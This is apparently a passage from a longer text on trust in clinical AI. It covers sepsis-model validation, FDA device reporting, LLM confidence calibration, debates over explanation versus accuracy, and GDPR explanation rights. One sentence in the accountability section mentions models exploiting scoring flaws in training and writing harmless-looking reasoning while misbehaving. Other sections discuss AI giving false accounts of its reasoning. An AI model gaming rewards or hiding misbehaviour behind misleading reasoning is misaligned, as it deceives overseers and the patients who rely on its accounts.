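Epic's fact sheet gave its sepsis prediction model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. By these figures, only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

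Part of the gap came from how each side defined success. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could perform well by relying on their judgment. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, since the clinician learns nothing new from an alert at that point.

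The first version also performed poorly in later tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, from two county emergency departments, reports that random alerts would have had similar specificity. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

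Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each health system, they found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

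| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Alert score | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, for whom the model is unreliable. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

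How researchers count can change the result as much as the choice of hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham with its scores hidden from clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition the model was trained on, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. More than two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and such easy cases raise the overall figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. By the second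 method, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

Both the critics and Epic now recommend local testing. An Epic spokesperson quoted by the journalist Vaidya said local testing was consistent with the company's guidance to customers. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives.

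### What authorised devices publish

A clinician who wants this kind of evidence for another AI device will often find none. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries for 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries gave the sensitivity, 22% the specificity and 6.2% the positive predictive value. Fewer than one in ten reported results for any subgroup. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had data on patient outcomes.

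Reporting had not improved much by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised that year and finds that fewer than a fifth disclosed both sensitivity and specificity in full. (A later section covers US rules on model cards, which summarise how a clinical tool was built and tested.)

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 devices to registered trials. The title overstates what the search could establish. The researchers looked for trials mainly through links in FDA documents and acknowledge that they may have missed some. MASAI, a Swedish trial of an FDA-cleared product, appears to be missing, as their list includes no trial confined to a single country outside the US. The true number of devices tested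 on patient outcomes is therefore higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to be more than a small share of the 1,357 cleared.

Devices without published evidence may fail more often. Ren, Zheng and colleagues' *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices. They estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study, but both estimates were uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

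### Confidence in a single answer

Overall accuracy doesn't show a clinician which answers are wrong, so many systems attach a confidence level to each answer. A language model can generate a percentage when prompted. Researchers can also read the probability the model assigns to its answer, or repeat the question and see how often the answer stays the same. The generated percentage is a self-report, like a model's account of its process, but it has the advantage that anyone with enough cases can test it against the outcomes.

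The usual test sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share that were right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 medical exam questions from 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest calibration error, at 0.060 (6 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. GPT-4o had the largest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident.

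The average error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that difference is probably noise, since each specialty had only 100 questions and even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error by chance. An error of 0.10 does not imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues say, because a model that gives 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same error.

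A model can be well calibrated without its confidence helping to identify wrong answers. A model that is right 88% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 88% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score penalises both this failure and miscalibration. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

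ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used it on 15 models and 200 non-medical questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random among four options and always saying "25%" would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Accuracy also improves a Brier score, so these results aren't a pure measure of self-knowledge.

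The best models of early 2026 could therefore give useful confidence estimates on multiple-choice questions, while some cheaper ones from the same companies could not. Newer models have since replaced them, and a hospital would have to test the model it uses. Questions about images may be harder. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports overconfidence on questions about medical images in every model family tested, and larger models were no better.

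### Sets of answers and abstention

*Conformal prediction* replaces a system's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with known diagnoses that were not used to train the system.

1. For each case, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the system did badly.
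2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Say this is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the system gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the past ones, the score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the true diagnosis on the list. With *n* past cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor system will produce long lists.

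The 90% is an average over patients. The list could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of people with common diseases and 60% of people with rare ones, and the guarantee would still hold. It fails if the new patients differ from the old ones. A list can also mislead doctors, as in the radiology trial, where a list of five diagnoses made them more likely to accept a wrong first suggestion. A conformal list is longer when the system is less certain, which might warn doctors, but a trial would need to test that.

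A system can also decline to answer. Suppose a system would get 850 of 1,000 cases right, but passes its 200 least confident cases to a doctor. If it would have gotten 90 of those 200 wrong, its accuracy on the rest rises from 85% to 92.5%, but it also withholds 110 right answers. A stricter threshold prevents more errors and withholds more right answers, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how many doctors are available. MASAI used a milder version, in which a second radiologist also read the high-scoring cases.

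Language models are uneven at abstaining. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some of the five models they tested kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. The test is a little unfair, because a question can contain all the information needed and lack only the right option, which leaves a model that knows the answer with no honest choice. Still, an assistant that picks a wrong drug with high confidence because the right one is missing would be dangerous on a ward.

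The researchers also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, and accuracy hardly changed. The questions were still complete, so this result is not very worrying. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a more troubling result from another benchmark, in which training models to reason at length could make them worse at abstaining.

Another option is to ask several models and abstain when they disagree, but models can agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines this problem in medical language models and seeks an abstention method with a certified error rate.

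### Do the figures change what users do?

Only a few experiments bear on this question. In the previous section's trial of 72 physicians, accuracy ratings improved diagnostic scores. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the model expressed uncertainty.

In the skin study, lay people who saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence still became much less accurate when the prediction was wrong, though the loss was smaller than when written reasons were added. Every group saw the confidence figure, so the study can't show whether it helped.

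A high accuracy figure could also cause harm. A clinician who reads that a system is right 95% of the time has a good reason to stop checking its answers, and will then miss the errors in the other 5%. To measure this effect, researchers would have to show several groups the same right and wrong answers. One group would see only the answers, and the others would also see the system's overall accuracy, its confidence in each case, or its reasons. Researchers would then have to report the results for the wrong answers separately.

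### Where a good record misleads

A system's average accuracy may not apply to a particular patient. Its accuracy on similar patients is more relevant, but matching on more details leaves fewer cases. If a system was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, its true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. If it was right for 9 of the 10 newborns with a cleft palate and a heart defect, its true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. A justification is most useful when there are so few similar cases, because the clinician can check the reasons against the particular baby.

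Performance records also go out of date. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, though it adds that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed hospital. The system itself can also change. This happens far more often with language models than with Transpara, the mammogram-reading product tested in the MASAI trial. MASAI used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Because the top score also decides which mammograms get a second reader,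 the trial's results don't automatically carry over to version 2.1.

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass any test in which the same shortcut works. More records from hospitals that sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care would only have confirmed that these patients seldom died. Likewise, a chest X-ray classifier that relies on the portable scanner's mark will pass external validation at every hospital that uses portable scanners for its sickest patients. Its record will look excellent until it is used at a hospital where staff use portable scanners for everyone, and there it will fail.

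Developers and hospitals can look for such shortcuts by choosing test sites with different practices, or by editing the suspect feature and seeing whether the output changes. If the model is built from readable curves, an expert can inspect them directly. These checks investigate the system's process, and they are still needed when accuracy figures are good. But the developer or hospital can do them once, before the system goes into use, with methods that have themselves been tested. A clinician reading the system's own account of one case is much less able to find the problem.

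## Is tested accuracy enough, or are people owed reasons?

Even when a hospital has good performance data for a system and has checked it for shortcuts, a patient may ask why the system recommended surgery. Some ethicists think the performance data is a good enough answer, because in medicine tested accuracy matters more than explanation. Others think people need reasons before they can consent to a treatment or challenge a decision. The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because their arguments give almost no support to offering a false account of how the system reached its recommendation, and a justification would meet most of the demands for reasons.

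### Aspirin, lithium and accuracy

The ethicist Alex John London made the case for accuracy in 2019. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People expect experts to explain their advice because in some fields, such as structural engineering, experts understand the causes well. An engineer can say why a bridge will stand.
2. Medicine often lacks this knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood.
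3. Where knowledge of causes is poor, careful testing is a better guide than theory.
4. A rule that all medical AI must be explainable would therefore harm patients whenever it led a hospital to choose a less accurate system, with no assured benefit to make up for it.

Medical history supports preferring tests to theories. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and only a series of trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and retinol early because the people who took them developed more lung cancer, and died more often, than the control group. London blames such harms partly on doctors' trust in plausible explanations.

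The comparison with drugs is weaker than it seems, though. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't describe what it does in the brain, but can justify the prescription by saying that the patient has bipolar disorder, that trials show lithium helps, and that this patient's kidneys are healthy enough to take it. Medicine tolerates unknown mechanisms, which resemble missing process accounts, but that doesn't mean it tolerates prescriptions without any reason for the particular patient. Trial results also carry over to later use more easily for a drug than for a language model, because every tablet contains the same substance, while the model gives a new answer to each question, including questions that no trial covered. The mammogram system in the Swedish screening trial is much more like a drug in this respect.

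London would accept some of this. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks researchers have tested it on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare each system with usual care.

He also interprets the asthma and pneumonia case differently from Caruana and colleagues. On his view, the model correctly predicted who would die given usual care, which included sending people with asthma to intensive care. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed the care. This is correct, but somebody had to notice that the hospital needed a different prediction, and the team in the 1990s noticed because the pattern was stated in a readable rule. A trial might also have revealed the problem, possibly through patients' deaths.

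This position does not support giving a false account of how a system reached its decision. London points out that people can rationalise almost any decision afterwards, and that such rationalisations do little to keep a system reliable.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why a good record can justify believing a system's results. A doctor needs good grounds for believing a result before acting on it. They argue that explanation software can't supply those grounds because it is usually as opaque as the system it explains. A doctor who looks at a heat map has to trust that it reflects how the network works.

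Their alternative, *computational reliabilism*, is to check whether the process gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence comes from comparing results with known cases, checking that the results aren't artefacts of the model's design, looking at how earlier uses turned out, and consulting experts. A doctor could then trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without knowing how the system calculated it.

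Their objection to explanation software is weakened by the fact that researchers can test an explainer in the same way as a diagnostic system, as they did with heat maps of brain scans. If a good record justifies trust in an opaque diagnosis, it should also justify trust in an opaque explainer. The paper says that reliabilism does not require transparency, but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable. Its formal definition also sets no threshold for reliability. It says only that a reliable system is more likely to be right next time than an unreliable one that was lucky last time, which gives little reassurance to a patient about to receive chemotherapy.

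Durán and Jongsma are more convincing when they argue that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Suppose a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, for safety. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. The same prediction supports both decisions, so better accuracy alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and they still see reasons to fear these algorithms.

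The doctors and parents need reasons for choosing one treatment over the other. A justification can give them those reasons, which concern the baby, the drugs and how much risk is acceptable. An account of how the network calculated the risk would add little, and a false account would distract them from the choice.

### False reassurance

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more practical case against requiring explanations. They argue that current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to achieve what people hope explanations will achieve.

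Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They object to using a second program to approximate an opaque model and produce reasons for its output, but not to models that people can read directly. The reasons the second program gives may not be what caused the output, but they make readers feel they understand it. This feeling, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", can make users overconfident. Requiring such explanations could also keep the most accurate systems off the market, if regulators approved only models simple enough to approximate well.

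The tests in earlier sections strongly support the claim that these reasons may not be the causes of the AI's answer, but the claim about overconfidence has less support. Written reasons made lay people more likely to follow a wrong skin diagnosis, but no trial has compared true accounts of how an AI reached its answer with false ones. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits the criticisms and concludes that healthcare does need explainable AI.

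The argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because it doesn't apply to justifications. A justification can mislead people about the diagnosis, but it isn't a claim about how the system works.

Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. Their example is a decision aid that a neonatologist and prospective parents use together to see how different uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating a very premature baby. Changing the inputs is an informal version of the deletion test, so it gives some evidence about the process but has the same limits.

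They make one exception. If a hospital used predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would want a readable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate. The case for accuracy is also weaker here because no test can show who ought to have had the machine, although later tests can show whether the system was right about a patient's kidneys.

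### A right to explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (2022), by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, focuses on institutions, such as courts, welfare agencies and some employers, that hold power over people who can't easily avoid them. Its argument has four premises.

1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*. They need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and contest mistakes.
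2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, whether they come from an algorithm or an ordinary bureaucracy.
3. People usually can't protect it without explanations.
4. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

The case of Kyle Behm supports the claim that people need explanations as well as evidence of accuracy. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Most applicants with the same score would not have known there was anything to complain about, because nobody had told them why the employer thought the test was relevant.

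An accuracy figure would have helped even less. Knowing that a test is right about 90% of applicants gives the other 10% no way to show that it was wrong about them. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can give the explanations people want, and recommends judging them by their outcomes instead. Outcomes can show that a system treats a group badly, and Vredenburgh agrees that statistical patterns are often the best way to detect discrimination. But a person who contests a decision also needs to know what it was based on.

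Vredenburgh rejects false explanations as useless or harmful, because someone who relies on one may change their behaviour for nothing or contest the wrong point. On this view, institutions owe people a plain statement of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free expert help, but usually not an account of the motives behind one decision. For example, an Australian government system estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once the method was public, recipients could correct the mistakes without knowing how the software had handled their own files.

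This is close to a justification, but the stated rule has to be the one the institution actually applies. If the institution had written up a sensible rule afterwards, the recipients would have been arguing against the wrong calculation. Vredenburgh's right therefore requires a true process account, but only of the policy as a whole, not of each output.

The weakest part of Vredenburgh's argument is the claim that software can explain complex algorithms cheaply and that approximate rules are often good enough. The experiments with SHAP and LIME, including the one in which a classifier's use of race stayed hidden, make this doubtful. But Vredenburgh is stricter about high-stakes decisions that harm people or withhold something they are entitled to. For these, Vredenburgh argues, an institution may not use an opaque procedure if people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules. Babic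 and colleagues reach much the same conclusion with their dialysis exception, although they start by arguing against explanation.

A diagnosis is different, because there is no rule for the patient to meet and usually no opposing institution. Vredenburgh's argument therefore gives patients little claim to know how a system reached a diagnosis, unless an insurer or hospital uses it to refuse them care. (Legal rights to explanation are a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

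### Informed consent

Consent gives patients another claim to reasons. A patient's consent means little unless they understand the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives. The argument is that if a doctor can't explain a recommendation, the patient can't understand it well enough to agree, so doctors shouldn't rely on systems that can't explain their outputs. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) links explainability to informed choice in this way, and recommends that physicians be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

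The argument doesn't show that explaining a recommendation requires explaining the system. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. A surgeon can describe what a scan shows, how likely the diagnosis is and what may happen if the patient waits, without knowing how a network scored the scan. If the surgeon has no grounds for the recommendation apart from the system's output, the surgeon should tell the patient so and describe the system's track record.

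*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, makes a similar distinction. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability. The difference may be partly that a clinician who stands between the system and the patient can give their own reasons.

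Consent does require patients to know what the system ranks treatments by. Suppose it ranks them by how long patients survive, but a patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma think the problem here is a lack of choice, not opacity, and want systems to offer several suitable treatments, with the risks of each. That helps, but a patient who sees five options in order may still not realise that the order reflects survival alone. The developer can state this without tracing how the system handled any one case.

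A false account of how an AI system chose a drug can undermine a patient's consent. Suppose a woman with kidney disease asks whether the system considered her condition. It says it did, but her condition had no effect on its choice. If she agrees to the drug because of that answer, her consent is based on false information, even if the drug is safe for her. A doctor who looks up the drug's safety in kidney disease gives her a better basis for deciding, one that doesn't depend on what the system considered.

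### Do people meet this standard?

People also misreport their reasons, as the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, therefore ask why anyone should expect more of a machine. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises:

- Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
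- If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that human decisions, and the reasons people give for them, can be unreliable. Prejudicial publicity seems to affect judges about as much as jurors. A lender may decide within seconds based on an applicant's grooming, then give financial reasons later. Working in groups doesn't necessarily help, because people can accept a reason without considering whether it is good. In one experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. Emma Young's 2022 article for the British Psychological Society describes research by Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

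Zerilli and colleagues argue that human reasons are useful even though they don't describe the brain, because they justify an action in terms of beliefs and goals. They want comparable explanations of machine decisions, showing how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

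The fact that people rationalise doesn't justify letting machines do it. The driver might give up night shifts because of what the insurer told her, so the statement should be true. People put up with false accounts of how others reached their conclusions mainly because they can't detect them. They can use a justification instead, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. A doctor can set out the evidence for DiGeorge syndrome and admit to not knowing what first brought it to mind. By the same standard, a machine could justify its conclusion but decline to explain how it got there.

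Hill rejects the claim that AI need only be as transparent as people are. Human thinking may be opaque, but it is opaque in similar ways from one person to the next, and it changes slowly. AI systems differ widely, change quickly and may discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. Hill also calls human opacity safe, which is too generous given how much harm prejudice has done. But the point about unfamiliar errors is sound. GPT-4o-mini's exam accuracy, for example, fell sharply when researchers shuffled the answer options, and it is hard to imagine that happening to a doctor. Hospitals know from long experience how tired or overconfident doctors go wrong, and have built checks to catch those errors.

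Zerilli and colleagues themselves allow a higher standard where machines could do considerably better than people. In 2018 they knew of nobody who claimed this for transparency, but there is now a reasonable argument for it. Researchers can give a model the same case, or an edited version, as often as they like, whereas a doctor would remember the patient. Developers can use such tests to check a model's stated reasons, and it is fair to expect them to do so before the model presents those reasons as an account of how it reached its answer.

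### Who answers for the decision?

Another reply to the double-standard objection is that a human professional can be questioned and held responsible. Zerilli and colleagues answer that penalties exist because people have motives to behave badly, which machines lack. Their answer looks weaker now that researchers have seen models exploit flaws in their scoring during training and write harmless-looking reasoning while misbehaving.

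Besides deterring carelessness, questioning lets an inquiry compare a doctor's answers with the notes and find a test that the doctor skipped. The answers also commit the doctor to a line of reasoning. A doctor who says that a clear scan ruled out heart failure will have to explain reading a similar scan differently next month. A language model may give a different account each time someone asks, and has no licence or reputation to lose if the accounts conflict.

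This is a good reason to keep a responsible person in charge, but that person doesn't need the system to explain its reasoning. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. A doctor who uses an AI system can likewise offer justification or performance data by saying why they relied on it for this patient, what its track record was, which findings they checked and what else they considered.

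The doctor can't vouch for an untested account of how the system reached its answer, and repeating it could make a later inquiry harder. Babic and colleagues warn that after-the-fact explanations can obscure the source of a mistake. If a chest X-ray system wrongly reports pneumonia because of the mark from the portable scanner, but the explanation it gives is a shadow in the left lung, investigators may spend their time on the shadow and never look at the mark.

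## What explanation is a person legally owed?

People in the European Union have a right to a true account of how an automated system reached a decision about them, provided no human really made the decision. When a professional reads the system's output and then decides, the person affected can usually demand much less. Most patients whose doctors use AI are in this position. British law is similar. In the United States, what a person is owed depends on the state and on who made the decision.

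### The GDPR and the word "explanation"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data also require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

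Suppose a health insurer uses a language model to decide claims, and no employee reviews the rejections. The model rejects a claim for physiotherapy, with a note that the treatment isn't medically necessary. Article 22 covers this decision, so the patient can use Article 15(1)(h) to ask the insurer for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, gives them a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it doesn't. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which isn't binding by itself. The phrase in Article 15 also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which require organisations to tell people how their data is used, often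 before any decision exists. On this reading, people could learn how a system works in general but not why it decided against them. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person concerned, and should at least let them exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

### Who makes the decision when a score decides?

Before the EU's Court of Justice reached that dispute, it had to deal with organisations that only supply a score. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. If the lender alone makes the decision, the applicant may get no explanation of the score, because the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated it and the agency hasn't decided anything. In December 2023 the court closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the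 lender "draws strongly" on it.

Outside lending too, an organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, or by buying the recommendation from another company.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) then settled whether the right to an explanation exists. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

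In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain its logic, or at least by failing to give enough reasons why it couldn't. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, though the agency had told CK nothing more. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency owed her.

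The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court relied partly on recital 71 and partly on the argument that people can't use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 22 itself doesn't mention an explanation, but the Court found the right in Article 15.

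The Court of Justice of the EU also ruled that a complex formula isn't enough of an explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A person must at least learn which of their data the system used. The Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must learn how it used them, but the release isn't binding.

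### Could an unfaithful rationale meet this standard?

If "actually applied" has its ordinary meaning, a rationale that doesn't describe how the model reached its decision could not satisfy Article 15(1)(h). Suppose the insurer's model rejected the physiotherapy claim mainly because of the clinic's name, which appears in many rejected claims in its training data. The insurer's statement that the treatment isn't medically necessary would then describe a procedure that it didn't apply. The statement might be medically sound and justify refusing to pay, but Article 15(1)(h) requires the insurer to explain the procedure it did apply. A notice that the rationale may not describe how the model reached its decision would make the insurer more honest, but it wouldn't give the patient that explanation.

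The ruling doesn't require an organisation to trace the model's internal activity. The insurer could adapt the deletion test from earlier sections by submitting the claim many times with the clinic's real name and many times with another. If the model rejected 18 of 20 submissions with the real name and 3 of 20 with the other, the insurer would have good evidence for a short statement that the clinic's name affected the result.

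A true statement of this kind can still mislead by omission. The insurer might correctly tell the patient that the model would have accepted a claim for six sessions instead of ten, but never mention the clinic. The Court didn't say how many such statements a person should receive or who should choose them, and it left the Vienna court to judge whether they are sufficient. An organisation that picks its own examples will tend to pick harmless ones. Barez and colleagues' completeness condition would be a sensible test for national courts to use.

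An organisation can't decline to explain a solely automated decision. If it has no tested account of how its system makes decisions, it has to obtain one, switch to a system it can explain, or have a person actually make the decision. A lender that uses a short list of readable rules has the easiest task, since it can state them.

### Checking the account, and trade secrets

A right to a true explanation is of little use if nobody can check whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the data the agency had used, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether it had treated her consistently.

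Jean Richard de la Tour, an Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice of the EU on the case, rejected disclosure of the algorithm but said people must have enough information to verify a consistent "causal link" between the stated method and the result. This comes close to legally requiring that explanations be faithful and that people be able to test whether they are.

The Court didn't repeat this test, although the Vienna judges had asked directly whether the information must let a person check its accuracy. It answered more narrowly that people can use their ordinary right of access to check the personal data behind a decision. If the agency had given CK one score and the phone operator another, she could ask for the score the operator used, and the agency would have to explain how it had reached that score. The agency therefore owes her a true account, but the judgment doesn't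 clearly give her a way to prove that an account is false.

CK had an unusual advantage because the score she received contradicted the decision. If the agency had sent her a fluent paragraph about irregular income, she would have had no reason to doubt it. The right therefore protects people least from plausible explanations that fit the result, which are the kind language models are best at producing. A data protection authority is better placed to catch them, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work. It could ask an insurer for its test results or request new tests.

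Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that an organisation making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much to disclose. The Court of Justice also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. A hospital or insurer therefore could not refuse all explanation by saying that its software supplier keeps the method confidential. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

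The ruling came in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court found in CK's favour. The Court of Justice doesn't decide the underlying dispute, so the case then went back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a phone contract that far, and a patient who needs treatment couldn't wait that long.

### When a doctor makes the decision

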